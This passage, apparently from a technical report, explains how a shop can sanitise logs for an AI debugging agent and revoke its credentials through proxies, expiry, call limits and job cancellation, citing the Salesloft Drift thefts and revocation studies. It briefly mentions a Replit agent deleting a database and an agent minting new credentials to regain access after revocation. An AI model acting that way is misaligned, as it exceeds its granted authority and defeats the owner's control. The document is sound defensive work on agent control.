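The shop can keep the agent away from other sources by blocking web search and limiting the agent's database account to the view described earlier, which contains no names or addresses. The agent then can't look up an unfamiliar error message unless the shop lets it reach a few documentation sites. These restrictions also don't apply to a thief who takes the sanitised copy elsewhere.

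Dropping the phone model from the logs removes up to 5.3 bits of identifying information, but the agent can no longer discover that refunds fail only on Fairphones. If the engineer later restores a field, the agent can combine it with everything it already has, so the engineer should check all the released fields together.

In a week's log, rounding times to the hour reduces each timestamp from 19.2 bits of information to at most 7.4. The agent then can't tell which of two events in the same hour came first, or match a line with the payment service's own records. The sanitiser could instead shift every timestamp by the same secret amount, which preserves the order and the gaps. However, anyone who knows the real time of one event can then work out the others.

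**Minimum group sizes.** The shop can require every combination of identifying fields to apply to at least *k* customers, a rule called k-anonymity, and withhold the combinations that don't. If *k* is 10, the shop could prepare a summary like this on its own side of the trust boundary:

```
SELECT country, error_code, COUNT(DISTINCT customer_pseudonym)
FROM refunds_for_agent
GROUP BY country, error_code
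HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT customer_pseudonym) >= 10;
```

The query counts customers, not log lines, because 50 lines from one customer would otherwise pass as a group of 50. The rule hides rare faults, including any that affect fewer than ten people. It also fails to protect a group whose members all have the same problem. If all ten customers in a group have closed bank accounts, an attacker who knows that Nora is in the group can infer that her account is closed.

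Deleting the sanitised copy after each investigation leaves fewer records to link, but it doesn't remove copies that have already left the shop. It also leaves the agent without older logs, so the agent can't tell when a fault has been getting worse for months.

The agent could be limited to **aggregate queries**, which return totals instead of individual log lines. These can answer many questions about how common a fault is, but the agent can't use them to follow one refund through the system. Subtracting one total from another can also single out a person. If 41 customers in Ireland had a failed refund and 40 of them don't own a Fairphone, exactly one does. A rule that withholds totals below ten wouldn't prevent this, because both totals are above ten.

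**Differential privacy.** This method adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. For every possible answer, and with the two sides either way round:

```
Pr(answer with Nora's data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(answer without Nora's data)
```

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. To count customers, the shop can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. The distribution's curve is symmetrical, with a sharp peak at zero. If ε is 0.5, including Nora changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.65, and the count is off by 2 on average. That is accurate enough to answer the earlier question of whether the `account_closed` errors come from one customer or 50, but not to tell whether a fault affects one customer or none.

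The noise has to match the largest difference that one person can make. If the agent counts failures instead of customers, and one customer can cause 50 of them, the average error rises from 2 to 100. The ε values of separate questions also add up. Ten questions at 0.5 give a total ε of 5, which raises the factor from 1.65 to 148. The shop therefore has to limit the total, and a debugging agent that asks many small questions will soon reach that limit.

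Lermen and colleagues object that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases and don't account for attacks like theirs. The objection is stronger for k-anonymity, which requires someone to decide in advance which fields could identify people. The guarantee of differential privacy holds regardless of the attacker's skill or outside knowledge, but it covers only answers with added noise, so it doesn't protect a log line that the agent reads directly.

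### Pseudonymous and anonymous data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. Data is usually still covered after names are replaced with pseudonyms. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation* (2025) explains that the European Data Protection Board's January 2025 guidelines treat pseudonymised data as personal if someone could use additional information to link it to an individual. Even if the shop deletes the key *k*, the remaining fields may identify someone.

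In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for a recipient who lacks the key, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, was in dispute with the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. The board had collected comments from people who lost money when a Spanish bank failed, and passed them to an outside firm with codes in place of names. Because the board could identify the people, it had to tell them, when it collected the comments, who would receive them.

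Under the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026, the shop still could not, in most cases, send its sanitised logs to an AI company as anonymous data. A company that processes data on someone else's behalf has to judge from that other party's position whether the data is anonymous. In one of the draft's examples, an online retailer sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the excerpts are personal data for the agency too. The same would apply to an AI company that runs the refund agent on the shop's instructions.

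McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises the draft's three tests for data that is meant to be anonymous. The data must not contain a combination of attributes that singles out one person, be linkable to another dataset about that person, or support a specific and meaningful inference about them. Data that passes all three tests is safely anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The shop's log lines contain a pseudonym and an exact time, so they would probably fail all three.

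According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), data can count as anonymised if the remaining risk of identification is insignificant, for example because identifying someone would take disproportionate time, cost or effort. A contract that forbids the recipient to identify anyone counts for less than a law that does. If an agent can do for a few dollars what used to take an investigator hours, some data that once met this standard may no longer meet it. The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically.

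The draft was open for comments until 30 October 2026, and the law may change. The European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the EU's member states had rejected that change. They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. An explanatory note from the Council of the EU places these standards in a new Article 29a. The member states still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

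## What can be taken back, and how quickly

Suppose the shop's engineer has given the refund agent a surrogate token and a week of sanitised logs, and now wants to withdraw both. Disabling the surrogate takes a moment, but deleting the logs doesn't affect any copy that has already left the shop. This difference leads to an argument about how to treat authority and data:

1. The owner can disable a surrogate at the proxy without changing the real credential or disturbing anyone else who uses it.
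2. If the real credential leaks, the owner can rotate it, and the leaked copy stops working.
3. Nobody can recall data that someone has already read.
4. Therefore the owner can grant authority provisionally and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but has to limit data before the agent reads it.

Without a proxy, the refund program, the accounting software and the agent might all hold the same payment key. To revoke the agent's access, the engineer would have to rotate the key and install the new one in the other two programs, and any program the engineer forgot would stop working. With a proxy, the engineer can disable the agent's surrogate without affecting the other programs. Rotation is also easier if every program uses the key through the proxy, because the engineer replaces it in one place.

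The first premise holds only if the agent never obtained the real key. If the key may have reached the agent through an old settings file or a service's reply, the engineer also has to rotate it.

### Revocable forwarders

The idea behind the first premise comes from capability systems, a type of operating system design. A program in such a system can use a resource only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies the resource and gives permission to use it. Programs can copy their capabilities and pass them on. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, examined the conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later. Redell expected the public to share large computers like electricity and telephone networks. Strangers would do business on these machines, and their relationships would change when someone left a company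 or fell behind on a bill. Redell wanted access to change with these relationships as painlessly as possible, and designed a way for a program to lend access to another program it didn't trust.

Many researchers came to believe that capabilities could not be revoked. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this the "Irrevocability Myth". They accept that only the holder of a capability can remove it, so they propose giving the holder a capability to an intermediary instead of to the resource itself. The *Caretaker Pattern* entry in C2 Wiki, a programmers' reference, traces this technique to Redell's thesis.

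In their example, Alice wants to let Bob use Carol for a while. Alice creates two linked forwarders, F and R, gives F to Bob and keeps R:

```
before    Bob → F → R → Carol
after     Bob → F → R
```

Bob sends messages to F as if it were Carol, and R passes them on to her. To end the arrangement, Alice makes R drop its reference to Carol. Bob still has F, but messages he sends to it no longer reach Carol. If Bob has passed F to a friend, the friend loses access at the same moment.

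At the shop, Alice is the engineer, Bob the agent and Carol the payment service. The surrogate corresponds to F, and the proxy's record of what the surrogate stands for corresponds to R. A forwarder can also pass on only certain kinds of message, as the proxy does when its rule lets the agent look up refunds but not issue them.

Gutmann (2015), replying on a cryptography mailing list under the same title, objected that anyone can "demolish" a myth with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that may not work in practice. The forwarder does depend on all contact with Carol going through messages it can relay. Credential proxies meet this condition for ordinary web requests, but not for most databases. The forwarder also doesn't help if Carol replies by giving Bob a new, direct capability. Likewise, a new token that the payment service issued to the agent would keep working after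 the engineer disabled the surrogate.

### Actions that resist reversal

Some uses of authority are as permanent as a leak, even though the argument contrasts authority with data. Once the agent has refunded the €480 phone, disabling its surrogate token stops further refunds but does not bring the money back. The shop could try to recover the money by charging the customer again or going to court, but either attempt might fail.

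Whether someone can undo an action depends much more on the service that carried it out than on the credential. Jason Lemkin recovered the database that Replit's agent had deleted, but Binance could not simply cancel the transfers that emptied its wallets. Some services could delay actions, for example by holding each refund for a day before paying it, so that the engineer could cancel the bad ones.

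The engineer can withdraw a read-only key at any time, but that doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Separating authority from data therefore doesn't quite show what can be taken back. For each kind of request, the engineer should ask what the shop would lose if the request were a mistake. The shop can provisionally allow the agent to look up single refunds or issue refunds of a few euros. Large refunds, deletions and bulk exports still need the limits and approval described earlier, however quickly the engineer can disable the surrogate.

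### Data that the owner can still control

The third premise is also too strong. What the agent has read exists as text in its context, notes and files. If these are all on machines the shop controls, the engineer can end the session and delete them, which the shop could not do with a human contractor's memory. But this works only if the agent has had no way to send the data elsewhere and the engineer knows every place that might contain a copy.

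A contributor to Tahoe-LAFS (2009), a distributed file-storage project, considered a similar case, in which Alice offers Bob a file and then changes her mind. She can withdraw the offer until Bob collects the file, so she wants to know whether he has. The shop can tell whether its sanitised logs have been collected by recording every time someone opens them. If the engineer withdraws the logs before anyone has opened them, there is nothing to recall.

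Copied data can also lose its value. An expected delivery time matters little once the parcel has arrived, and a working key in a log becomes useless when its owner rotates it. But Nora Byrne's email address, together with the fact that she closed a bank account, could help a fraudster for years. This information may reveal more as attackers combine it with other sources.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

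A series of thefts in 2025 tested all three premises. Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, belonged to the sales software company Salesloft. Hundreds of companies had given Drift OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records. Attackers stole the tokens without needing to trick the chat agent. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, they had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025.

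*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the attack, dates the thefts of customer data from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the active tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. As the argument predicts, this one measure cut off the thieves everywhere at Salesforce, but it came twelve days after the thefts began.

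The network company Cloudflare, one of the victims, published a detailed timeline (Cloudflare, 2025). The attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent the next two days exploring, retrieving some records and looking up the system's limits on requests. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide it. The revocation three days later came too late, as Cloudflare saw no attacker activity after the export. If someone had noticed the first login and revoked the token within four days, the main export would have failed.

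Customers also learned of the theft late. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to invalidate their existing tokens, but didn't mention that anyone had stolen them (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August.

The first revocation was also incomplete. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had used tokens from another Drift integration to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it revoked those tokens separately. The identity management company Okta points out that each customer's systems accepted Drift's tokens independently, with no shared signal to warn the others. Okta sells products that provide such signals, but its description fits the timeline.

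Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers searched the stolen text for passwords and for keys to other services. Cloudflare had never asked customers to include keys in support cases, but some had pasted them in. The company searched its own copy of the stolen text, found 104 working Cloudflare keys and rotated them in late August. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Rotation made this part of the stolen data useless, but the thief had more than a week to use the keys first.

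According to Cloudflare's timeline, the attacker tested a Cloudflare customer's key, obtained from an unknown source, on 9 August and found that it was no longer valid. Customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers cannot be invalidated in this way. Fewer secrets and personal details in the support cases would have reduced the loss, even with the same twelve-day delay.

### Lookup, expiry and call limits

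After the engineer decides to withdraw access, the number of calls the agent can still make depends on how that decision takes effect. There are three common methods. The proxy can look up the surrogate token on every request and refuse the request if the engineer has disabled the token. A credential can expire at a set time. Or it can work for a set number of calls, after which its holder must ask for a new one, and the engineer can refuse.

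Suppose the agent makes 20 calls a second. In the worst case, the engineer decides to withdraw a credential just after the agent receives it:

```
lookup      20 calls a second × 0.5 seconds  =    10 calls
expiry      20 calls a second × 300 seconds  = 6,000 calls
call limit                                       50 calls at most
```

The half-second in the first line is an assumed delay between the engineer's command and the change at the proxy. If the engineer is equally likely to act at any point in the credential's life, the average for expiry is 3,000 calls, half the worst case.

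A call limit works like an expiry time that gets shorter as the agent makes calls faster. An agent making 20 calls a second uses up a 50-call credential in 2.5 seconds. For a slow agent, a 300-second expiry is stricter. An agent making one call a minute could make at most five more calls before a 300-second credential expired, but could use a 50-call credential for most of an hour. A credential with both limits stops working when it reaches either one.

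To look up whether a credential is still valid, a service needs a connection to whoever keeps the list of valid credentials. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) discuss tokens that a service can check using only the signatures inside them. They think these tokens are extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. Asking an outside service whether each token is still valid solves this but slows every call, and they think the delay is usually worth it.

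At the shop, every request already passes through the proxy, so a lookup there adds almost no delay. A call limit therefore barely changes how fast the engineer can shut the agent out, but it does restrict the agent before anyone notices a problem.

### A simulation of revocation

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) used a simulation to compare four ways of revoking an agent's access. A credential records a permission that its owner may have since withdrawn, and Parakhin, a data engineer at Okta, noticed that multi-core processors have a similar problem. Each core keeps its own copy of some data, and when one core changes the data, the others may go on using old copies.

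For each method, the table gives the worst case and the average number of calls that agents made after losing permission. The worst cases use "speed" to mean calls per unit of simulated time.

| Method | Worst case | Sales agent | Payment agents | Agent with a sudden burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify every agent at once | Speed × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Check at intervals | Speed × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
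| Expiry | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Call limit | The limit | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

In Parakhin's simulation, a sales agent made 100 calls per time unit. Its owner revoked the credential at the start, when it had 60 units left to run. Waiting for it to expire allowed 6,000 calls, while the call limit allowed 50. Parakhin presents this 120-fold difference as the main finding. It follows directly from the numbers chosen, and every repetition gave the same answer. The simulation confirms that the program followed the formulas, but it isn't evidence about real agents. The formula for checks at intervals also matches the simulation only with a network delay of one unit, although the scenario specifies five.

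The payment scenario had ten agents, some of which had received their authority from others. Each agent acted in about half of the time units. Immediate notification did best. Expiry did slightly better than the call limit because the credentials happened to have only 20 units left when the owner revoked them. Slow agents can also take a long time to use up a call limit, and the longest that any agent kept its revoked access averaged 37 units with the call limit and 20 with expiry.

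In the third scenario, a monitoring program detected a burst of calls from an agent and automatically revoked its access. Checking at intervals worked best because the next check came about two time units later, whereas notification took ten. In the expiry test, the credential was set to expire after 3,000 units, but the simulation ended after 300. The figure of 2,950.8 calls, and Parakhin's claim that the call limit was 184 times better, therefore depend on when the simulation stopped.

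Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not have credentials limited only by time. The arithmetic supports this for credentials that last minutes. But a call limit, like CapSeal's quota, doesn't restrict what each call can do. Fifty refunds of €480 would cost the shop €24,000, and a single export could contain every customer's details. An attacker who knows the limit can choose the most damaging calls, which Parakhin acknowledges as an open problem. The shop would do better to limit the total amount refunded and the number of records read.

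Call limits also apply to each credential separately. If the refund agent can start ten helpers and each receives its own credential for 50 calls, together they can make 500. Lower limits add overhead because credentials must be renewed more often. Parakhin estimates that about 2% of calls need a renewal if the limit is 50, and 10% if it is 10. No revocation method erases what an agent learned before it lost access, as Parakhin points out.

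### Surrogates or short-lived credentials

If the refund agent held a real but short-lived credential, as Hartman prefers, and the service didn't check for revocation, the engineer might have to wait for the credential to expire. If it lasted one minute, the agent could make up to 1,200 more calls after the engineer decided to stop it. With a surrogate, the engineer can block the next request that reaches the proxy. A stolen short-lived credential, unlike a stolen surrogate, may also work on any computer, unless Hartman's signing method or something similar protects it.

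A short-lived credential is safer than a surrogate without an expiry time when nobody notices a problem, because it stops working by itself, while the surrogate keeps working until someone disables it. METR's stolen key worked for three weeks because nobody had noticed the theft. Expiry also works when the engineer can't reach the proxy, for example during a network failure.

A short lifetime doesn't help if the thief can renew the credential. According to The Hacker News, the attackers in the Drift case had stolen refresh tokens, which allow this. That may explain how a theft that ended in June could still give access in August. A short lifetime protects the shop only if the issuer checks that the agent should still have a credential before replacing it, and keeps the means of renewal away from the agent.

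The two methods also work together. The agent can hold a surrogate that expires when its task ends, and the proxy can exchange it for a real credential that lasts a few minutes. The engineer can then stop the agent at the proxy, and a real credential that leaks from the proxy soon stops working. fnox's leases and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent already use short-lived credentials in this way. If a service can't issue short-lived credentials, the shop should at least get a separate key for each agent, so that the engineer can revoke an agent's key at the service without disturbing the accounting software.

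### Changed secrets in running sessions

The first premise also depends on how the proxy treats an agent that is already running when the owner changes or removes a secret, which varies between products.

| Product | When a changed secret takes effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | On a running session's next call |
| Docker, secret for one sandbox | Immediately |
| Docker, secret for all sandboxes | When the user recreates the sandbox |
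| OpenClaw | In a new command within a new run |

In Claude Managed Agents, when the owner updates a key in the vault, running sessions use the new value on their next call. Anthropic's announcement of the feature covers changed keys but not deleted ones, though the owner could presumably cut off a running session by replacing the key with a meaningless string. The service can also run agents on a schedule, starting a new session each time. Ending one session doesn't prevent the next, so the owner also has to pause or archive the schedule.

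Docker can fetch a key from a password manager when the proxy needs it, and by default keeps it for 55 minutes. If the engineer removes the key from the password manager but doesn't revoke it at the payment service, the agent may be able to keep using it for the rest of that time. At 20 calls a second, an agent could make 66,000 calls in 55 minutes. Docker has a setting that avoids the delay by fetching the key for every use. Its guide also gives a command for removing a stored secret, but doesn't specify whether a running sandbox loses access to it.

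According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, each command that the agent starts receives a fixed copy of the list of secrets and the hosts where it may use them. Changing a secret or its hosts doesn't affect commands that are already running. To end a running command's access immediately, the user has to stop the command. OpenClaw ends the access before shutting down the program, so the program can't send another authenticated request while shutting down. Data that the proxy has already passed to the network still goes out.

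Stopping one OpenClaw command doesn't stop the others the agent has started, and a background command keeps its access after the agent's turn ends. A user who only tells the agent to stop could therefore leave a script running with a working surrogate. Shutting down the gateway, the OpenClaw program that manages the agents, revokes every command's access.

Before relying on any of these products, the engineer should test the cut-off with a harmless request. The test takes a minute. The engineer starts a script that looks up the same refund every second, disables the surrogate, and counts how many more lookups succeed. The engineer should then repeat the test with a second script running in the background.

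### Delegated tokens and queued jobs

Even a perfect cut-off at the proxy stops only requests the agent hasn't sent yet. Suppose the agent has asked the payment service to issue 400 refunds at midnight, and the service has accepted the job. An engineer disables the surrogate token at 10 p.m. The service no longer needs the agent's credential, so it will still issue the refunds at midnight unless someone cancels the job.

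Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an agent places a job in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The owner then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that the agent's program has closed. All three steps succeed, but another machine can still take the job from the queue and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

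Each of the owner's observations proves less than it seems to:

| What the owner sees | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The service confirms a cancellation | Work that has already started may finish |
| The agent's program closes | Jobs on other machines may continue |
| The service rejects the agent's token | Other tokens created with its help may still work, and so may jobs the service has already accepted |

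Cancellation is weak partly by design. In MCP and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, a request to cancel doesn't guarantee that the other side will stop. A remote system may already have passed the point where it can stop safely.

Miller and colleagues' forwarders still work if the agent shares its surrogate with a helper, because the helper's requests also go through the proxy. They don't help if the agent has used its access to create a new real credential. The refund agent's rule should therefore prevent it from creating keys or user accounts, which it could use to get back in after the engineer disables the surrogate.

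Cancelling everything the agent started can also be wrong. Zhu and Wang consider a helper that works for two owners. If one withdraws permission, shutting down the helper would stop legitimate work for the other. But if the helper continues, it might finish the first owner's jobs under the second owner's authority.

One solution records whose authority each job depends on. When an owner withdraws permission, the system stops issuing new authority under it, and every connected service blocks later actions that depend on it. Each service then accounts for jobs it accepted before the block and messages still in transit. A job may continue under another owner's permission only if that permission is sufficient by itself and the system records the switch. The system reports the agent's authority as ended only if every service has supplied complete evidence. If a service can't do so, the result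 is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't turn that into a success.

In the tests, a scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority at its source. Adding a barrier where the action would take effect stopped it in two other runs. The tests used no outside providers, so they show that the design works as intended but not how many real services could support it. A payment service that can't list or cancel scheduled refunds would leave the shop with an indeterminate result. A barrier also doesn't reverse anything the service did before setting it up.

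After disabling the surrogate, the engineer can search the proxy's record of the agent's requests by hand for any that created a job, schedule or credential, then cancel what they created at the service concerned. This is much easier if the proxy's rule never allowed such requests.

### When several proxies must learn of a revocation

A small shop has one proxy, which both records that a surrogate is disabled and refuses the next request. A large company may have many proxies or gateways, each with its own stored copy of the agent's permissions, and a central system has to inform them all. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide this process into six stages:

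1. The central system records the revocation.
2. It puts a message in a queue for delivery.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent's requests and confirms this.
6. Nobody observes any further effects from the agent during a set period.

An agent can still have access after an administrator sees the acknowledgement at the third stage. Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 rented machines. Two receiving systems each passed messages to four gateways, and the researchers blocked the connection between one system and its gateways. That system still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways went on accepting requests, and 112 of the 225 test calls changed a file or a database. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

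The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines. The 112 calls are just the ones the researchers had assigned to the four isolated gateways. The experiment shows what happens when this fault occurs, but Liu and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs.

The researchers also ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, on ten tasks, twice each, and revoked its access just after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls in total, all of which failed. When the revocation was stored but not enforced, it made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes. The agent succeeded at few tasks in any version of the test, so a more capable one might have done more in the same time.

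Asking each gateway for confirmation catches most of this, but Liu and colleagues found that it isn't always enough. They applied different rules for judging completion to eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that counted a revocation as complete once the message was stored wrongly accepted the other seven. A rule that required confirmation from every gateway still wrongly accepted five, because effects had occurred anyway or the evidence about them was missing. The company therefore also needs to check the records of the services the agent was using.

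A gateway that has lost its connection to the central system can't receive a revocation message. The company can prepare for this by making each gateway's stored permissions expire after a few minutes unless the central system renews them. A disconnected gateway then stops accepting the agent's requests automatically. But it also stops accepting requests from every other agent behind it, so a network fault that would otherwise have gone unnoticed could interrupt their work.
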